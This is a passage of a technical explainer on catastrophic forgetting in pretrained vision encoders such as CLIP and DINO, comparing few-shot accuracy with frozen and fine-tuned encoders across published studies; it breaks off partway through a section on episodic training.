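# Catastrophic forgetting when pretrained vision encoders are fine-tuned on narrow data

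## Pretrained image encoders and what further training changes

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability when a neural network trains on something new. In computer vision, it occurs in large image encoders, which a laboratory trains once on millions or billions of images and other people then adapt to a particular job, such as sorting satellite photographs or identifying birds. Further training on a limited set of images usually raises accuracy on similar images but often lowers it on others.

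### Encoders, embedding spaces and heads

An image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, usually several hundred to several thousand, called the image's embedding. The numbers work like coordinates, so each image becomes a point in the embedding space. A good encoder gives similar embeddings to images with similar content and visual characteristics (Fifty, Duan and colleagues, 2023, *Context-Aware Meta-Learning*). Many papers call the encoder the backbone and the embeddings features.

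To classify images, an encoder needs a head, a small component that turns embeddings into class predictions. The simplest head is linear and has one list of weights per class. It multiplies the embedding by each list, entry by entry, adds up the products for each class, and picks the class with the highest total.

Most of the evidence on forgetting comes from two families of encoders. One is OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on them. Each training step compares every image in a batch of N pairs with every text, which gives N² combinations. Training raises the cosine similarity (a measure of how nearly two embeddings point in the same direction) of the N true pairs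 and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. Each batch had 32,768 pairs, so every image was compared with its own text and 32,767 wrong ones.

Because CLIP embeds images and texts in one space, it can classify images with no further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a phrase such as "A photo of a crane" for each class, the text encoder embeds the phrases, and CLIP assigns each image to the class whose phrase embedding is closest to the image's own. The text embeddings act as the weights of a linear head. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes of everyday objects, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. It did poorly on satellite images, German traffic signs and tumour detection in lymph node tissue. Weaknesses like these are a common reason to train an encoder further.

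*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, which trains an image encoder without text. DINO takes several crops of one image and feeds them to two networks with the same architecture, a student and a teacher. The teacher receives only the large crops, while the student receives the small ones as well and is trained to reproduce the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's. The two networks could meet the training goal by giving the same output for every image, which would be useless. To prevent this, the teacher's output is centred, which stops any one dimension from dominating, and sharpened, which stops the output from becoming uniform. A small DINO encoder reached 78.3% accuracy on ImageNet when each test image was classified by a vote among the nearest labelled training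 images.

In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled this approach up to an encoder with 7 billion weights. Without any further changes to those weights, it outperformed specialised fine-tuned systems at object detection and image segmentation.

The usual explanation for why an encoder works on tasks outside its training is that the training was broad. To build CLIP's dataset, Radford and colleagues searched for text matching 500,000 different queries, and telling apart captions on so many subjects requires embeddings that reflect dog breeds, street signs, places and activities. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) explicitly assume that some shared set of features serves both the images in a new task's training set and images unlike them, and that pretraining has found something close to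 that set. This assumption will not always hold. If pretraining covered a subject thinly, later training has less to damage and more to add.

### Which weights move

The ways of using an encoder differ in which weights they update.

| Method | Encoder weights | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot (CLIP) | fixed | text embeddings of the class names, no training |
| Linear probing | fixed | linear, trained on labelled images |
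| Full fine-tuning | updated, starting from their pretrained values | trained at the same time |

An encoder is frozen when its weights stay fixed while something on top of it trains. Linear probing is the simplest case, but the part on top can be larger. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) trained a head of about 2.1 million weights on top of the frozen 7-billion-weight DINOv3, which gives 4,096 numbers per image. The head had roughly 0.03% as many weights as the encoder. Fifty and colleagues train a whole second network on top of an encoder, which they freeze to avoid distorting its embedding space.

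Full fine-tuning has several variants. With CLIP, one can discard the text encoder after using it to set the head's starting weights, or keep it and update both encoders together. The head can start from random values, the class-name embeddings or a finished linear probe. This starting point matters, and it is central to Kumar and colleagues' proof that fine-tuning can distort embeddings.

Fine-tuning generally gives higher accuracy than linear probing on the task at hand, but Radford and colleagues evaluated their encoders with linear probes. They argued that fine-tuning adapts the embeddings to each dataset and so can hide the failures of pretraining, whereas a linear head is too inflexible to make up for them. For the same reason, linear probes are useful for studying the damage that fine-tuning does to an encoder.

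### Episodes, ProtoNet and MetaOpt

Many experiments on this subject use very small classification tasks called episodes. A K-way N-shot episode has a support set of N labelled images from each of K classes, and the classifier must label a set of query images from the same classes. A 5-way 1-shot episode therefore has five labelled images, and a 5-way 5-shot episode has twenty-five. Random guessing gets 20% in both. In *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2022) use the conventional 15 query images per class and average accuracy over 600 episodes, since accuracy on a single episode depends heavily on which images it contains.

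Researchers also train on episodes. They draw thousands of episodes from a set of training classes and update the model using its errors on the query images. The test episodes use different classes. miniImageNet, a common benchmark cut from ImageNet, has 64 classes for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. Because the test images are still ImageNet photographs, success on them is weak evidence about performance on paintings or medical scans.

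Two classifiers recur. ProtoNet, which Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, introduced, averages the support embeddings of each class and assigns a query to the class with the nearest average. With f for the encoder and S_k for the support images of class k, the average (or prototype) is

$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i \in S_k} f(x_i)$$

and the probability that a query x belongs to class k is

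$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-d(f(x), c_k))}{\sum_{j}\exp(-d(f(x), c_j))}$$

where d is a distance. Snell and colleagues preferred squared Euclidean distance, while Hu and colleagues, who put ProtoNet on top of DINO and CLIP encoders, used cosine distance. In the 1-shot case the average is just the embedding of one image, so an odd background or an unusual pose shifts the whole class. ProtoNet as defined here has no weights of its own. Whatever it learns during training, it learns by changing the encoder.

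MetaOpt replaces the average with a support vector machine, a linear classifier that tries to leave a margin between classes. Lee, Maji and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization*, fit one in every episode. It looks for one weight vector w_k per class such that each support image scores higher for its own class than for any other by at least 1. Images that miss this target incur a penalty ξ_n, and the fit minimises

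$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \lVert w_k \rVert^2 + C\sum_n \xi_n$$

where C sets how much the misses cost. Unlike an average, each class boundary takes account of the images on the other side of it. The calculation stays cheap because one can rewrite the problem with one unknown per support image and class: 25 unknowns in a 5-way 1-shot episode and 125 in a 5-way 5-shot one, however long the embeddings are. The problem is also convex with a single best solution, and this allows calculus to work out how that solution would shift if the support embeddings shifted. Errors on the query images can then pass back through the fitted classifier into the encoder's weights.

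Fifty and colleagues ran both classifiers with the encoder frozen and again while training it, which is an unusually direct test of how much training the encoder hurts performance.

### Two kinds of loss

People who say that fine-tuning harms generalisation may mean either of two things.

Fine-tuning can lower accuracy on the same classes in new kinds of images. For example, a model fine-tuned on photographs of ImageNet objects may do worse on sketches of those objects. The same classification head still applies, and the literature calls this change in the images a distribution shift. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. It scored 98% on CIFAR-10 and 82% on STL, a similar set from another source. The 16-point gap alone doesn't show forgetting, because STL might be harder for any model. Testing for forgetting requires comparing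 the fine-tuned encoder with the same encoder left frozen, both on STL.

Fine-tuning can also lower accuracy on unrelated classes or tasks. CLIP fine-tuned to distinguish car models, for example, may become worse at recognising textures or handwritten digits. The head trained on cars can't classify these, so any test needs a new head. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues, 2023) calls this loss concept forgetting, and measures it as the difference in accuracy between linear probes fitted on another dataset before and after fine-tuning.

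One of these losses can occur without the other. Fine-tuning on photographs of birds could plausibly improve accuracy on drawings of birds and reduce it on traffic signs. That is a good trade-off for a company that will only ever classify birds, but it may be a bad one for a company that wants to use a single encoder in twenty products. Episode tests on distant image collections don't separate the two losses, because the classes and the style of the images change together.

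### Worse embeddings or a head that no longer fits

Accuracy can fall because the encoder has lost knowledge or because the old head no longer fits its embeddings. Suppose further training only shuffled the order of the numbers in every embedding, in the same way for all images. All distances between images would stay the same, but an old head would apply its weights to the wrong numbers and produce nonsense. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) uses this case to argue that a drop in measured accuracy need not mean lost knowledge, and proposes fitting a fresh linear probe before and after further training as a better test.

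A network can lose much of its accuracy on an old task while its activations keep most of the information needed for that task. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), networks learned one half of CIFAR-10 and then the other. In one architecture, accuracy on the first half fell from 86.9% to 47.5%, and fitting a new linear model to the network's activations brought it back to 80.2%. In two others, accuracy fell from about 77% to 59% and from about 80% to 59%, and refitting recovered all but about one point. However, the new linear model used activations from throughout the network and relied more on the earlier layers after the second task, so some of the information it recovered may have been missing from the final embeddings.

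A similar pattern appears when researchers try to make a network forget. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) examines image classifiers altered to forget one class and finds that several score 0% on that class, although a linear probe on their embeddings can still identify it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) likewise separates fast suppression of behaviour from slower drift in internal representations.

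Training a new head can reduce accuracy on other datasets even when the encoder is frozen. Radford and colleagues fitted a linear head to CLIP's frozen embeddings using ImageNet's training images. Compared with zero-shot use, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%. It fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R (artistic renditions of ImageNet objects), 3.8 on ObjectNet and 2.8 on ImageNet Sketch. The encoder was the same with the new head as in zero-shot use, so the head accounts for all of these drops.

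A fall in zero-shot accuracy can also overstate the damage to the image embeddings. If fine-tuning updates CLIP's image encoder but not its text encoder, the two may drift out of alignment. Zero-shot accuracy will then fall even where, as Mukhoti and colleagues point out, the image embeddings still separate the classes well. ProtoNet and MetaOpt largely avoid this ambiguity because they build a new classifier from the support images in every episode, so a fall in their accuracy points to worse embeddings.

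### Where the term comes from

The term "catastrophic forgetting" comes from research on connectionist networks, the small neural networks that psychologists of the 1980s used as models of memory. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, credits a 1989 paper by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen and one by Roger Ratcliff with bringing the problem to light. McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on the 17 sums that involve adding one until it got them all right, then trained it on the sums that involve adding two. Accuracy on the old sums fell to 20% within five rounds of the new training, 1% after ten and zero by the fifteenth. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget the first, but gradually.

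Early researchers suspected that a failed test might overstate how much a network had forgotten. They measured "savings", the time a network saved when it relearned the old material, and often found that a network that no longer gave any right answers could relearn them quickly. French notes that later work found deeper forgetting as well. There was also an early hint that pretraining helps. French's workshop summary, *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, describes experiments by Phil Hetherington in which prior training on many items of the same type virtually eliminated the interference.

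Most research on forgetting since then has studied continual learning, in which a network learns a sequence of tasks and should keep all of them. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes standard deep networks as almost completely lacking this ability. Fine-tuning a pretrained encoder is different because there is often only one new task, and the person doing the training may not care about any other. There is also no definite old task to retest. A network that learned to add one can be tested on all 17 sums, but CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images that outsiders cannot inspect, and no list exists of what it could recognise. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that nobody can say exactly what such a model forgot, only how it now performs on chosen datasets, so every estimate of the damage depends partly on that choice.

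## Few-shot tests of CLIP with a frozen and a trained encoder

Some of the most direct evidence that further training can damage CLIP comes from an experiment with a different purpose. Fifty and colleagues wanted an image classifier that could learn any new classes from a few labelled images and immediately classify the next one, much as a chatbot learns from examples in its prompt. Updating the weights for every request would take too much time and memory, so the model has to use the weights it already has. They built a new model for this task and compared it with ProtoNet and MetaOpt, each with CLIP frozen and with CLIP trained.

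### How the experiment worked

The encoder was CLIP's ViT-Base, a mid-sized vision transformer (a network that cuts an image into patches and relates each patch to the others). It outputs 768 numbers per image. The code that Fifty and colleagues released loads OpenAI's original weights and takes 224-by-224-pixel images.

Training images came from ImageNet-1k (the 1,000-class set), MSCOCO (photographs of everyday scenes), Fungi (photographs of fungus species) and WikiArt (paintings). Fifty and colleagues chose this mix to cover ordinary objects, fine distinctions between similar things and images that are not photographs. They turned each collection into 5-way episodes, both 1-shot and 5-shot. Each batch had 525 images, with 5 support images and 520 queries for 1-shot, or 25 support images and 500 queries for 5-shot.

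The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, peaked at 0.00001. Fifty and colleagues describe it as fixed in their main text, but according to their appendix it rose from zero over the first 9,600 steps, then fell to a tenth of its peak over the next 360,000. They tried no other values because training even one model took so much computation. They used no dropout or weight decay, two common ways to reduce overfitting, and relied on early stopping with a window of 10 epochs (an epoch is one pass through all four collections).

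They then tested every model on 11 benchmarks, using 10,000 episodes for each score. No model in this comparison was trained on the benchmarks' training sets, and the weights stayed fixed during the tests.

In the trained versions of ProtoNet and MetaOpt, errors on query images updated the encoder throughout training. For the frozen versions, Fifty and colleagues did no training and applied each classifier, which needs only the support images, to CLIP's original embeddings. The experiment therefore compares CLIP as OpenAI released it with CLIP after one course of training. It cannot show whether a gentler schedule or a shorter run would have kept CLIP's accuracy on birds and aircraft.

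### ProtoNet gained near ImageNet and lost elsewhere

The table gives ProtoNet's accuracy in per cent. Random guessing scores 20.

| Benchmark | 1-shot, trained | 1-shot, frozen | 5-shot, trained | 5-shot, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniImageNet (everyday objects) | 92.1 | 85.3 | 97.1 | 96.0 |
| tiered-ImageNet (everyday objects) | 93.5 | 87.3 | 97.4 | 96.1 |
| Pascal (everyday objects) | 77.9 | 72.2 | 87.3 | 84.3 |
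| CIFAR-FS (tiny photographs) | 62.9 | 57.7 | 79.7 | 81.0 |
| ChestX (chest X-rays) | 22.4 | 22.7 | 25.3 | 25.8 |
| Pascal + Paintings | 49.6 | 52.2 | 63.5 | 70.6 |
| meta-iNat (species) | 78.4 | 84.5 | 89.4 | 94.8 |
| tiered meta-iNat (species) | 66.3 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 89.5 |
| Paintings | 38.3 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 64.1 |
| Aircraft (aircraft models) | 37.9 | 62.4 | 52.5 | 82.0 |
| CUB (bird species) | 59.4 | 87.0 | 77.3 | 97.1 |

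With one labelled image per class, training the encoder raised accuracy by five to seven points on the four benchmarks of ordinary objects and lowered it on the other seven, by around 25 points on birds and aircraft. Using five images per class did not remove these losses. The loss on Aircraft grew to 29.5 points, and the trained encoder misclassified 22.7% of queries on the CUB bird benchmark, compared with 2.9% for the frozen encoder. The gains on ordinary objects shrank to between one and three points, except on CIFAR-FS, where training now lowered accuracy slightly.

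Even the gains may overstate how much training improved few-shot learning. MiniImageNet and tiered-ImageNet are subsets of ImageNet, and MSCOCO's categories include all of Pascal's, so the encoder may have improved partly because it had trained on the classes in the tests. That improvement is still useful to someone who only cares about those classes, but it doesn't show that the encoder got better at classes it hadn't trained on.

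The losses on Paintings and on the species benchmarks are harder to explain by distance from the training data. WikiArt supplied paintings during training, yet accuracy on Paintings fell by 10 points at 1-shot and 16 at 5-shot. Accuracy on birds also fell sharply, even though the encoder had trained on telling similar species apart in Fungi. One possible reason is that the labels matter as well as the images. WikiArt's usual labels give a painting's style, genre or artist, while the Paintings benchmark asks which object a painting shows. Training an encoder to represent two Impressionist paintings similarly, whatever they depict, would not help it tell a painted horse from a painted boat. Fifty and colleagues do not test this explanation.

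ChestX says little about forgetting in either direction. Untouched CLIP scores 22.7% there, barely above guessing, so training had almost nothing to destroy.

### MetaOpt lost everywhere

Fifty and colleagues conclude that training with these methods often helps on benchmarks similar to ImageNet and significantly hurts on out-of-domain ones. This fits their ProtoNet results, but MetaOpt did worse with a trained encoder than with a frozen one on all 11 benchmarks, including those drawn from ImageNet, at both 1-shot and 5-shot. Some of the MetaOpt scores are below.

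| Benchmark | 1-shot, trained | 1-shot, frozen | 5-shot, trained | 5-shot, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniImageNet | 78.5 | 86.9 | 91.6 | 96.5 |
| tiered-ImageNet | 76.6 | 88.2 | 89.6 | 96.5 |
| Pascal | 63.7 | 72.8 | 81.7 | 84.4 |
| Paintings | 31.6 | 49.3 | 48.0 | 65.9 |
| tiered meta-iNat | 37.3 | 75.1 | 63.0 | 91.9 |
| Aircraft | 41.6 | 64.8 | 26.7 | 82.6 |
| CUB | 71.5 | 87.9 | 41.2 | 97.2 |

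Accuracy on MiniImageNet fell by 8.4 points at 1-shot. It should have risen if the encoder had merely specialised in ordinary photographs, so the drop suggests a more general problem with training. The Aircraft and CUB scores also suggest this, because they are lower with five labelled images per class than with one, while more examples improve accuracy on the other nine benchmarks. Unstable training could explain the lower 5-shot scores, but so could an error in the table. If the 1-shot and 5-shot scores for CUB and Aircraft were swapped, both would fit the pattern of the other benchmarks. In either case, MetaOpt scores far lower with a trained encoder than with a frozen one.

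There is also evidence that MetaOpt can train a strong encoder without damaging it. Hu and colleagues put MetaOpt on a small DINO encoder and trained both on MiniImageNet's training classes. Accuracy on the test classes was 92.2% at 1-shot, against 88.8% for the frozen DINO encoder with a nearest-average classifier. On CIFAR-FS, the same procedure raised 1-shot accuracy from 59.1% to 70.2%. The encoder, training data and frozen baseline all differ from those of Fifty and colleagues, so these results don't refute theirs. But they suggest that something specific to Fifty and colleagues' settings likely hurt their trained MetaOpt, so its losses are weak evidence about training encoders in general.

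### Distortion as an inference from accuracy

Fifty and colleagues believe that further training distorts the structure of CLIP's embedding space, causing catastrophic forgetting on out-of-domain tasks. They reason that CLIP learned a well-organised space from a vast number of images, and that training on datasets orders of magnitude smaller can corrupt it. As support, they cite the drops in ProtoNet's and MetaOpt's accuracy.

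Fifty and colleagues inferred this from accuracy. They did not compare the embeddings before and after training, and their plots of the embedding space show only encoders that had no further training. The drop does point to worse embeddings, because both classifiers start afresh in each episode, but several changes could have caused it. For example, training might have erased the details that separate a Boeing from an Airbus, or kept them while enlarging other differences until those dominate the distances. Fifty and colleagues did not run a linear probe with hundreds of labelled aircraft, which could tell these cases apart because it can learn to ignore the dominant directions, whereas ProtoNet weights every direction equally.

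The margins of error beside the reported scores, usually 0.1 or 0.2 points, cover variation between test episodes but not between training runs. Fifty and colleagues trained two versions of their own model that were nearly identical in effect. These scored 63.3% and 66.3% on Aircraft at 1-shot, a difference they attributed to randomness in training. A gap of three points between trained models can therefore mean very little, but ProtoNet's 24.5-point loss on the same benchmark is much too large to explain this way.

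### Models that lost accuracy on top of a frozen encoder

The same study suggests that freezing the encoder is not enough on its own. Fifty and colleagues also trained two older few-shot methods, SNAIL and GPICL, with CLIP frozen. Both treat an episode as a sequence. SNAIL reads the support images and their labels in order and then predicts the query's label, using alternating attention layers (which look back over earlier items) and convolution layers. GPICL uses a transformer instead, and pairs each image with the label of the image before it. In this study, the transformer was the size of ViT-Large, much bigger than the CLIP encoder.

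GPICL and SNAIL did very well on data similar to their training data. On MiniImageNet at 1-shot, GPICL reached 95.6% and SNAIL 93.6%, compared with 85.3% for frozen ProtoNet. Both did far worse than frozen ProtoNet on Aircraft, where SNAIL scored 35.8% against 82.0% at 5-shot, and GPICL scored 19.8%, no better than guessing, against 62.4% at 1-shot. On CIFAR-FS, which consists of tiny images of ordinary objects, GPICL scored 41.5% at 1-shot, compared with 57.7% for frozen ProtoNet.

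CLIP's embeddings were the same in all of these cases, so the information that separates aircraft for ProtoNet was still available to SNAIL and GPICL. The network on top had learned to use embeddings in a way that did not carry over. The results resemble ProtoNet's after its encoder was trained, with gains near ImageNet and heavy losses far from it, even though the encoder here did not change. A drop in out-of-domain accuracy therefore does not by itself show that the encoder was damaged. When there is a large trained network on top, the embeddings need to be tested separately.

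Fifty and colleagues suspect that SNAIL and GPICL struggle because they process the support images as an ordered sequence. The order carries no information, so these models have to solve a harder problem than necessary. This may explain why the two do worse than other models on frozen CLIP, though it doesn't obviously explain why they do so well on MiniImageNet.

MetaQDA makes a smaller addition to a frozen encoder. It represents each class by the mean and covariance of its embeddings, and it learns a prior over both during training, before it sees any support images. MetaQDA beat frozen ProtoNet in 21 of 22 comparisons, by 0.3 to 3.5 points, and its accuracy never collapsed. On Aircraft it scored 63.6% at 1-shot and 83.0% at 5-shot.

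The scores Fifty and colleagues report do not support very well their claim that MetaQDA benefits greatly from the large-scale training. Frozen MetaOpt, which needs no training beforehand, always scores within 1.3 points of MetaQDA. The MetaQDA results are better evidence that training a small classifier on frozen embeddings is safe than that it helps much.

### A large network above the frozen encoder

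CAML, designed by Fifty and colleagues, is also a large trained network on a frozen encoder, but it held up much better than SNAIL and GPICL. It has 302 million trainable weights, about three and a half times the number of weights in its CLIP encoder.

In each episode, CAML's frozen encoder turns every image into an embedding of 768 numbers. CAML appends a label vector of 256 numbers to each support image's embedding, and a learned vector that stands for "unknown" to the query's. A transformer then processes all the combined vectors together, so each can affect the others. A small final network converts the transformer's output at the query's position into a class.

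The label vectors have a particular geometry. All have the same length, and the angle between any two is the same and as wide as possible. For d classes and vectors of length one, this means

$$\langle \phi_i, \phi_j \rangle = \frac{-1}{d-1} \quad \text{for } i \neq j$$

which for five classes gives an angle of about 104 degrees. The numbering of classes in an episode is arbitrary, so no two labels should look more alike than any other two. When Fifty and colleagues let the label vectors train freely, they settled close to this arrangement anyway, at an average angle of 101 degrees. CAML also has no notion of the order of the support images, so shuffling them leaves the prediction unchanged.

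Because a frozen encoder never changes, one can compute each training image's embedding once and store it, while a model that trains its encoder has to recompute the embeddings at every step. Fifty and colleagues distribute stored embeddings with their code and note that they make training substantially faster.

CAML was the most accurate of the models without benchmark-specific training in 15 of the 22 comparisons. It scored 51.1% at 1-shot on Paintings, compared with 48.3% for frozen ProtoNet, and 91.8% on CUB, compared with 87.0%. Its advantage was larger on data similar to ImageNet, with 96.2% on MiniImageNet compared with 85.3%.

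In one of Fifty and colleagues' examples, the task is to classify images by artistic medium, and the query is an image of embroidery. In CLIP's embedding space, the query lies closest to the support image for oil painting, so frozen ProtoNet, frozen MetaOpt and MetaQDA all misclassify it. CAML takes the whole episode into account and matches the query to the embroidered support image. The embeddings contained information about texture, but it did not dominate the distances between them.

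CAML did not improve on frozen CLIP everywhere. On Aircraft, it scored 63.3% at 1-shot, about the same as frozen ProtoNet, and 79.1% at 5-shot, 2.9 points below it. On ChestX, it scored 21.5% at 1-shot and 22.2% at 5-shot, compared with 22.7% and 25.8% for frozen ProtoNet. These losses are tiny next to GPICL's, but on the data furthest from the training mix, CAML, with its 302 million trained weights, still did worse than ProtoNet's plain average of embeddings.

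Fifty and colleagues attribute the weak results on Aircraft and ChestX to the encoder itself. CLIP learned from internet captions, which may mention an aeroplane without specifying whether it is a Boeing 737 or an Airbus A380. If the captions don't distinguish the two, CLIP's embeddings are unlikely to either, and freezing the encoder can only preserve abilities it already has.

### Larger frozen encoders

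A weak frozen encoder can be replaced with a stronger one. Fifty and colleagues trained CAML on top of three frozen encoders: ResNet-34, an older and smaller convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet; CLIP's ViT-Base; and ViT-Huge, pretrained on Laion-2b, a collection of about two billion image-text pairs from the web. The table gives CAML's 1-shot accuracy with each encoder, in per cent.

| Benchmark | ResNet-34 | ViT-Base (CLIP) | ViT-Huge (Laion-2b) |
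|---|---|---|---|
| MiniImageNet | 94.7 | 96.2 | 98.6 |
| CIFAR-FS | 61.8 | 70.8 | 83.3 |
| CUB | 75.4 | 91.8 | 95.8 |
| Paintings | 46.1 | 51.1 | 54.7 |
| Aircraft | 45.1 | 63.3 | 81.8 |
| ChestX | 21.8 | 21.5 | 21.6 |

Replacing ViT-Base with ViT-Huge raised CAML's accuracy by 18.5 points on Aircraft, where training the encoder had lowered ProtoNet's accuracy by 24.5 points. Fifty and colleagues applied Hu and colleagues' procedure, which trains a DINO encoder with ProtoNet's objective, to each benchmark's own training classes. On Aircraft, this procedure reached 79.8% at 1-shot and 89.3% at 5-shot. CAML with ViT-Huge scored slightly higher, at 81.8% and 92.1%, without training on any aircraft benchmark.

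ViT-Huge differs from CLIP's ViT-Base in both size and pretraining data, so the table can't show which of the two matters. Fifty and colleagues say the cause is unclear. They also did not train the ViT-Huge encoder further, so their results don't show whether further training damages a larger encoder less.

Accuracy on ChestX did not change. When Fifty and colleagues projected the embeddings into two dimensions, ViT-Huge separated the aircraft classes better than CLIP's ViT-Base did, but neither encoder separated the chest X-ray classes reasonably well. On ChestX, then, the pretrained encoders have no useful class separation for freezing to preserve. Hu and colleagues' procedure did somewhat better when Fifty and colleagues ran it on the benchmark's own training data, reaching 27.0% at 1-shot and 32.1% at 5-shot, but that is still very poor.

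*Intervene or Trust CLIP?* (2026) proposes checking how well frozen CLIP handles each episode, using two measures calculated from the labelled support images. The first is the share of support images that CLIP assigns to the right class by comparing them with class names. The second is the average margin between an image's similarity to its own class name and its similarity to the closest wrong one. At 1-shot, the first measure is below 50% for nearly all episodes from ChestX and from ISIC, a set of skin lesion images, but above 50% for most episodes from satellite photographs (EuroSAT) and crop diseases. The support set can therefore be used to decide whether to adapt CLIP or leave it unchanged, and leaving it unchanged is usually a poor choice on medical images.

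### Similar tests by other groups

An earlier comparison of frozen and trained encoders had the opposite result. Hu and colleagues, whose practices Fifty and colleagues say they were matching, tested a nearest-average classifier on frozen encoders and on the same encoders after ProtoNet training on ImageNet alone. They used the ten datasets of Meta-Dataset, in which the numbers of classes and support images vary between episodes. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the ViT-Base versions of CLIP and DINO.

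| Test images | CLIP, untouched | CLIP, trained | DINO, untouched | DINO, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 60.7 | 76.0 | 74.9 | 76.7 |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 62.1 | 59.0 | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| Aircraft | 54.1 | 65.8 | 55.4 | 54.8 |
| CUB | 80.3 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Textures | 76.5 | 83.1 | 84.0 | 84.5 |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 62.9 | 65.5 | 59.6 | 60.6 |
| Fungi | 30.8 | 53.2 | 56.7 | 55.9 |
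| Flowers | 68.4 | 96.4 | 94.8 | 95.1 |
| Traffic signs | 47.3 | 58.7 | 51.8 | 56.8 |
| MSCOCO | 42.0 | 61.2 | 57.1 | 60.3 |

CLIP improved on nine of the ten collections and lost about three points on Omniglot, for an average gain of 12.4 points across all ten. It gained 11.7 points on Aircraft and 9.9 on CUB, where Fifty and colleagues had seen their largest losses with the same classifier and an encoder of the same size. DINO barely changed. Hu and colleagues also trained on eight of the collections at once and held out the traffic signs and MSCOCO. CLIP's accuracy still rose from 47.3% to 54.5% on the traffic signs and from 42.0% to 56.8% on MSCOCO.

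The learning rate does not explain the disagreement in any simple way. Hu and colleagues' peak rate was 0.00005, five times higher than Fifty and colleagues', and a higher rate would normally do more damage. Several other differences could matter:

- Hu and colleagues describe their CLIP as pretrained on YFCC100M, a public collection of 100 million images, while Fifty and colleagues used OpenAI's weights, which come from 400 million image-text pairs. An encoder with narrower pretraining has less to lose and more to gain.
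- ImageNet shares some classes with CUB, Aircraft and MSCOCO, as Hu and colleagues point out. Training on ImageNet alone may therefore have been partly in-domain for birds and aircraft. Fifty and colleagues' mix also included ImageNet, but it added three other collections.
- The untouched CLIP may have been performing below its real ability. Its 68.4% on flowers is well below the 88.0% that Hu and colleagues got from the smaller CLIP ResNet-50, so part of the large gain may be recovery from a poor starting point.

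None of these possible causes has been demonstrated, but the two sets of results together show that training CLIP's encoder with ProtoNet does not always harm its performance on birds and aircraft.

Freezing the encoder gave higher accuracy in a test with a different classifier on top. In *PictSure*, Schiesser, Haas and colleagues (2025) built a model much like CAML but with encoders pretrained without text. They trained a four-layer transformer on 10-way 5-shot episodes from ImageNet-21k, a set of 14 million images in 21,000 classes. With a ResNet encoder, accuracy was 82.6% when the encoder trained alongside the transformer from the start, 84.6% when it was frozen for an initial phase, and 88.4% when it was frozen throughout. With a vision transformer encoder, the best accuracy was 80% when the encoder was trained and 87% when it was frozen.

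These scores come from ImageNet-21k episodes, so the frozen encoder did better even on the kind of images that the model trained on. Schiesser and colleagues suggest that training the encoder shifts the embeddings that the transformer above it learns from, which makes the transformer's learning less stable. This explanation does not involve forgetting. The same problem could have contributed to losses elsewhere, but it cannot apply to ProtoNet, which has no trainable part above the encoder.

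Schiesser and colleagues also retested the published CAML model and got 63.6% on Aircraft at 1-shot and 76.6% at 5-shot, close to the original 63.3% and 79.1%. The rest of their benchmark comparison needs more caution. Their simplest baseline embeds images with a pretrained ResNet-18 and classifies each query by a vote among its nearest support images. It scores about 21% on MiniImageNet at 5-shot, which is close to guessing, while Hu and colleagues got 91.5% on the same benchmark from a pretrained ResNet-50 without fine-tuning. The low score seems more likely to come from an error in the baseline than from a poor encoder.

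*Fully Fine-tuned CLIP Models are Efficient Few-Shot Learners* (2024) argues for fine-tuning all of CLIP on a small set of labelled images, provided that training keeps the weight changes small and spreads them across the whole model. It compares this approach with MaPLe, which keeps CLIP's weights frozen and learns extra input vectors, called prompts, for both the image and text encoders. After MaPLe adapted CLIP to EuroSAT's satellite photographs, accuracy on a subset of ImageNet's classes fell from 72.43% to 40.43%. As with SNAIL and GPICL, accuracy fell even though the original weights had not changed, but here removing the prompts restores it.

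Newer few-shot studies mostly keep the encoder frozen. *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2026) compares ProtoNet with two transformer-based classifiers on the same frozen encoder, so any difference in accuracy must come from the classifier. *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* (2026) retrains SNAIL, GPICL and CAML on identical data with identical frozen encoders. This makes comparisons between classifiers cleaner, but because these studies don't also train CLIP itself, they can't show why Fifty and colleagues and Hu and colleagues got opposite results on birds and aircraft.

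## How episodic training overfits

ProtoNet training made CLIP worse at recognising birds and aircraft in an experiment by Fifty and colleagues, but better in one by Hu and colleagues. Both groups repeated the same basic training step over many thousands of episodes. This step strengthens some differences between images without controlling what happens to others.

### One training step

In each episode, ProtoNet embeds the images, averages the support embeddings of each class and converts each query's distances to these averages into class probabilities. The loss for a query is −log p, where p is the predicted probability of its true class. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each encoder weight would change the loss, and the optimiser moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

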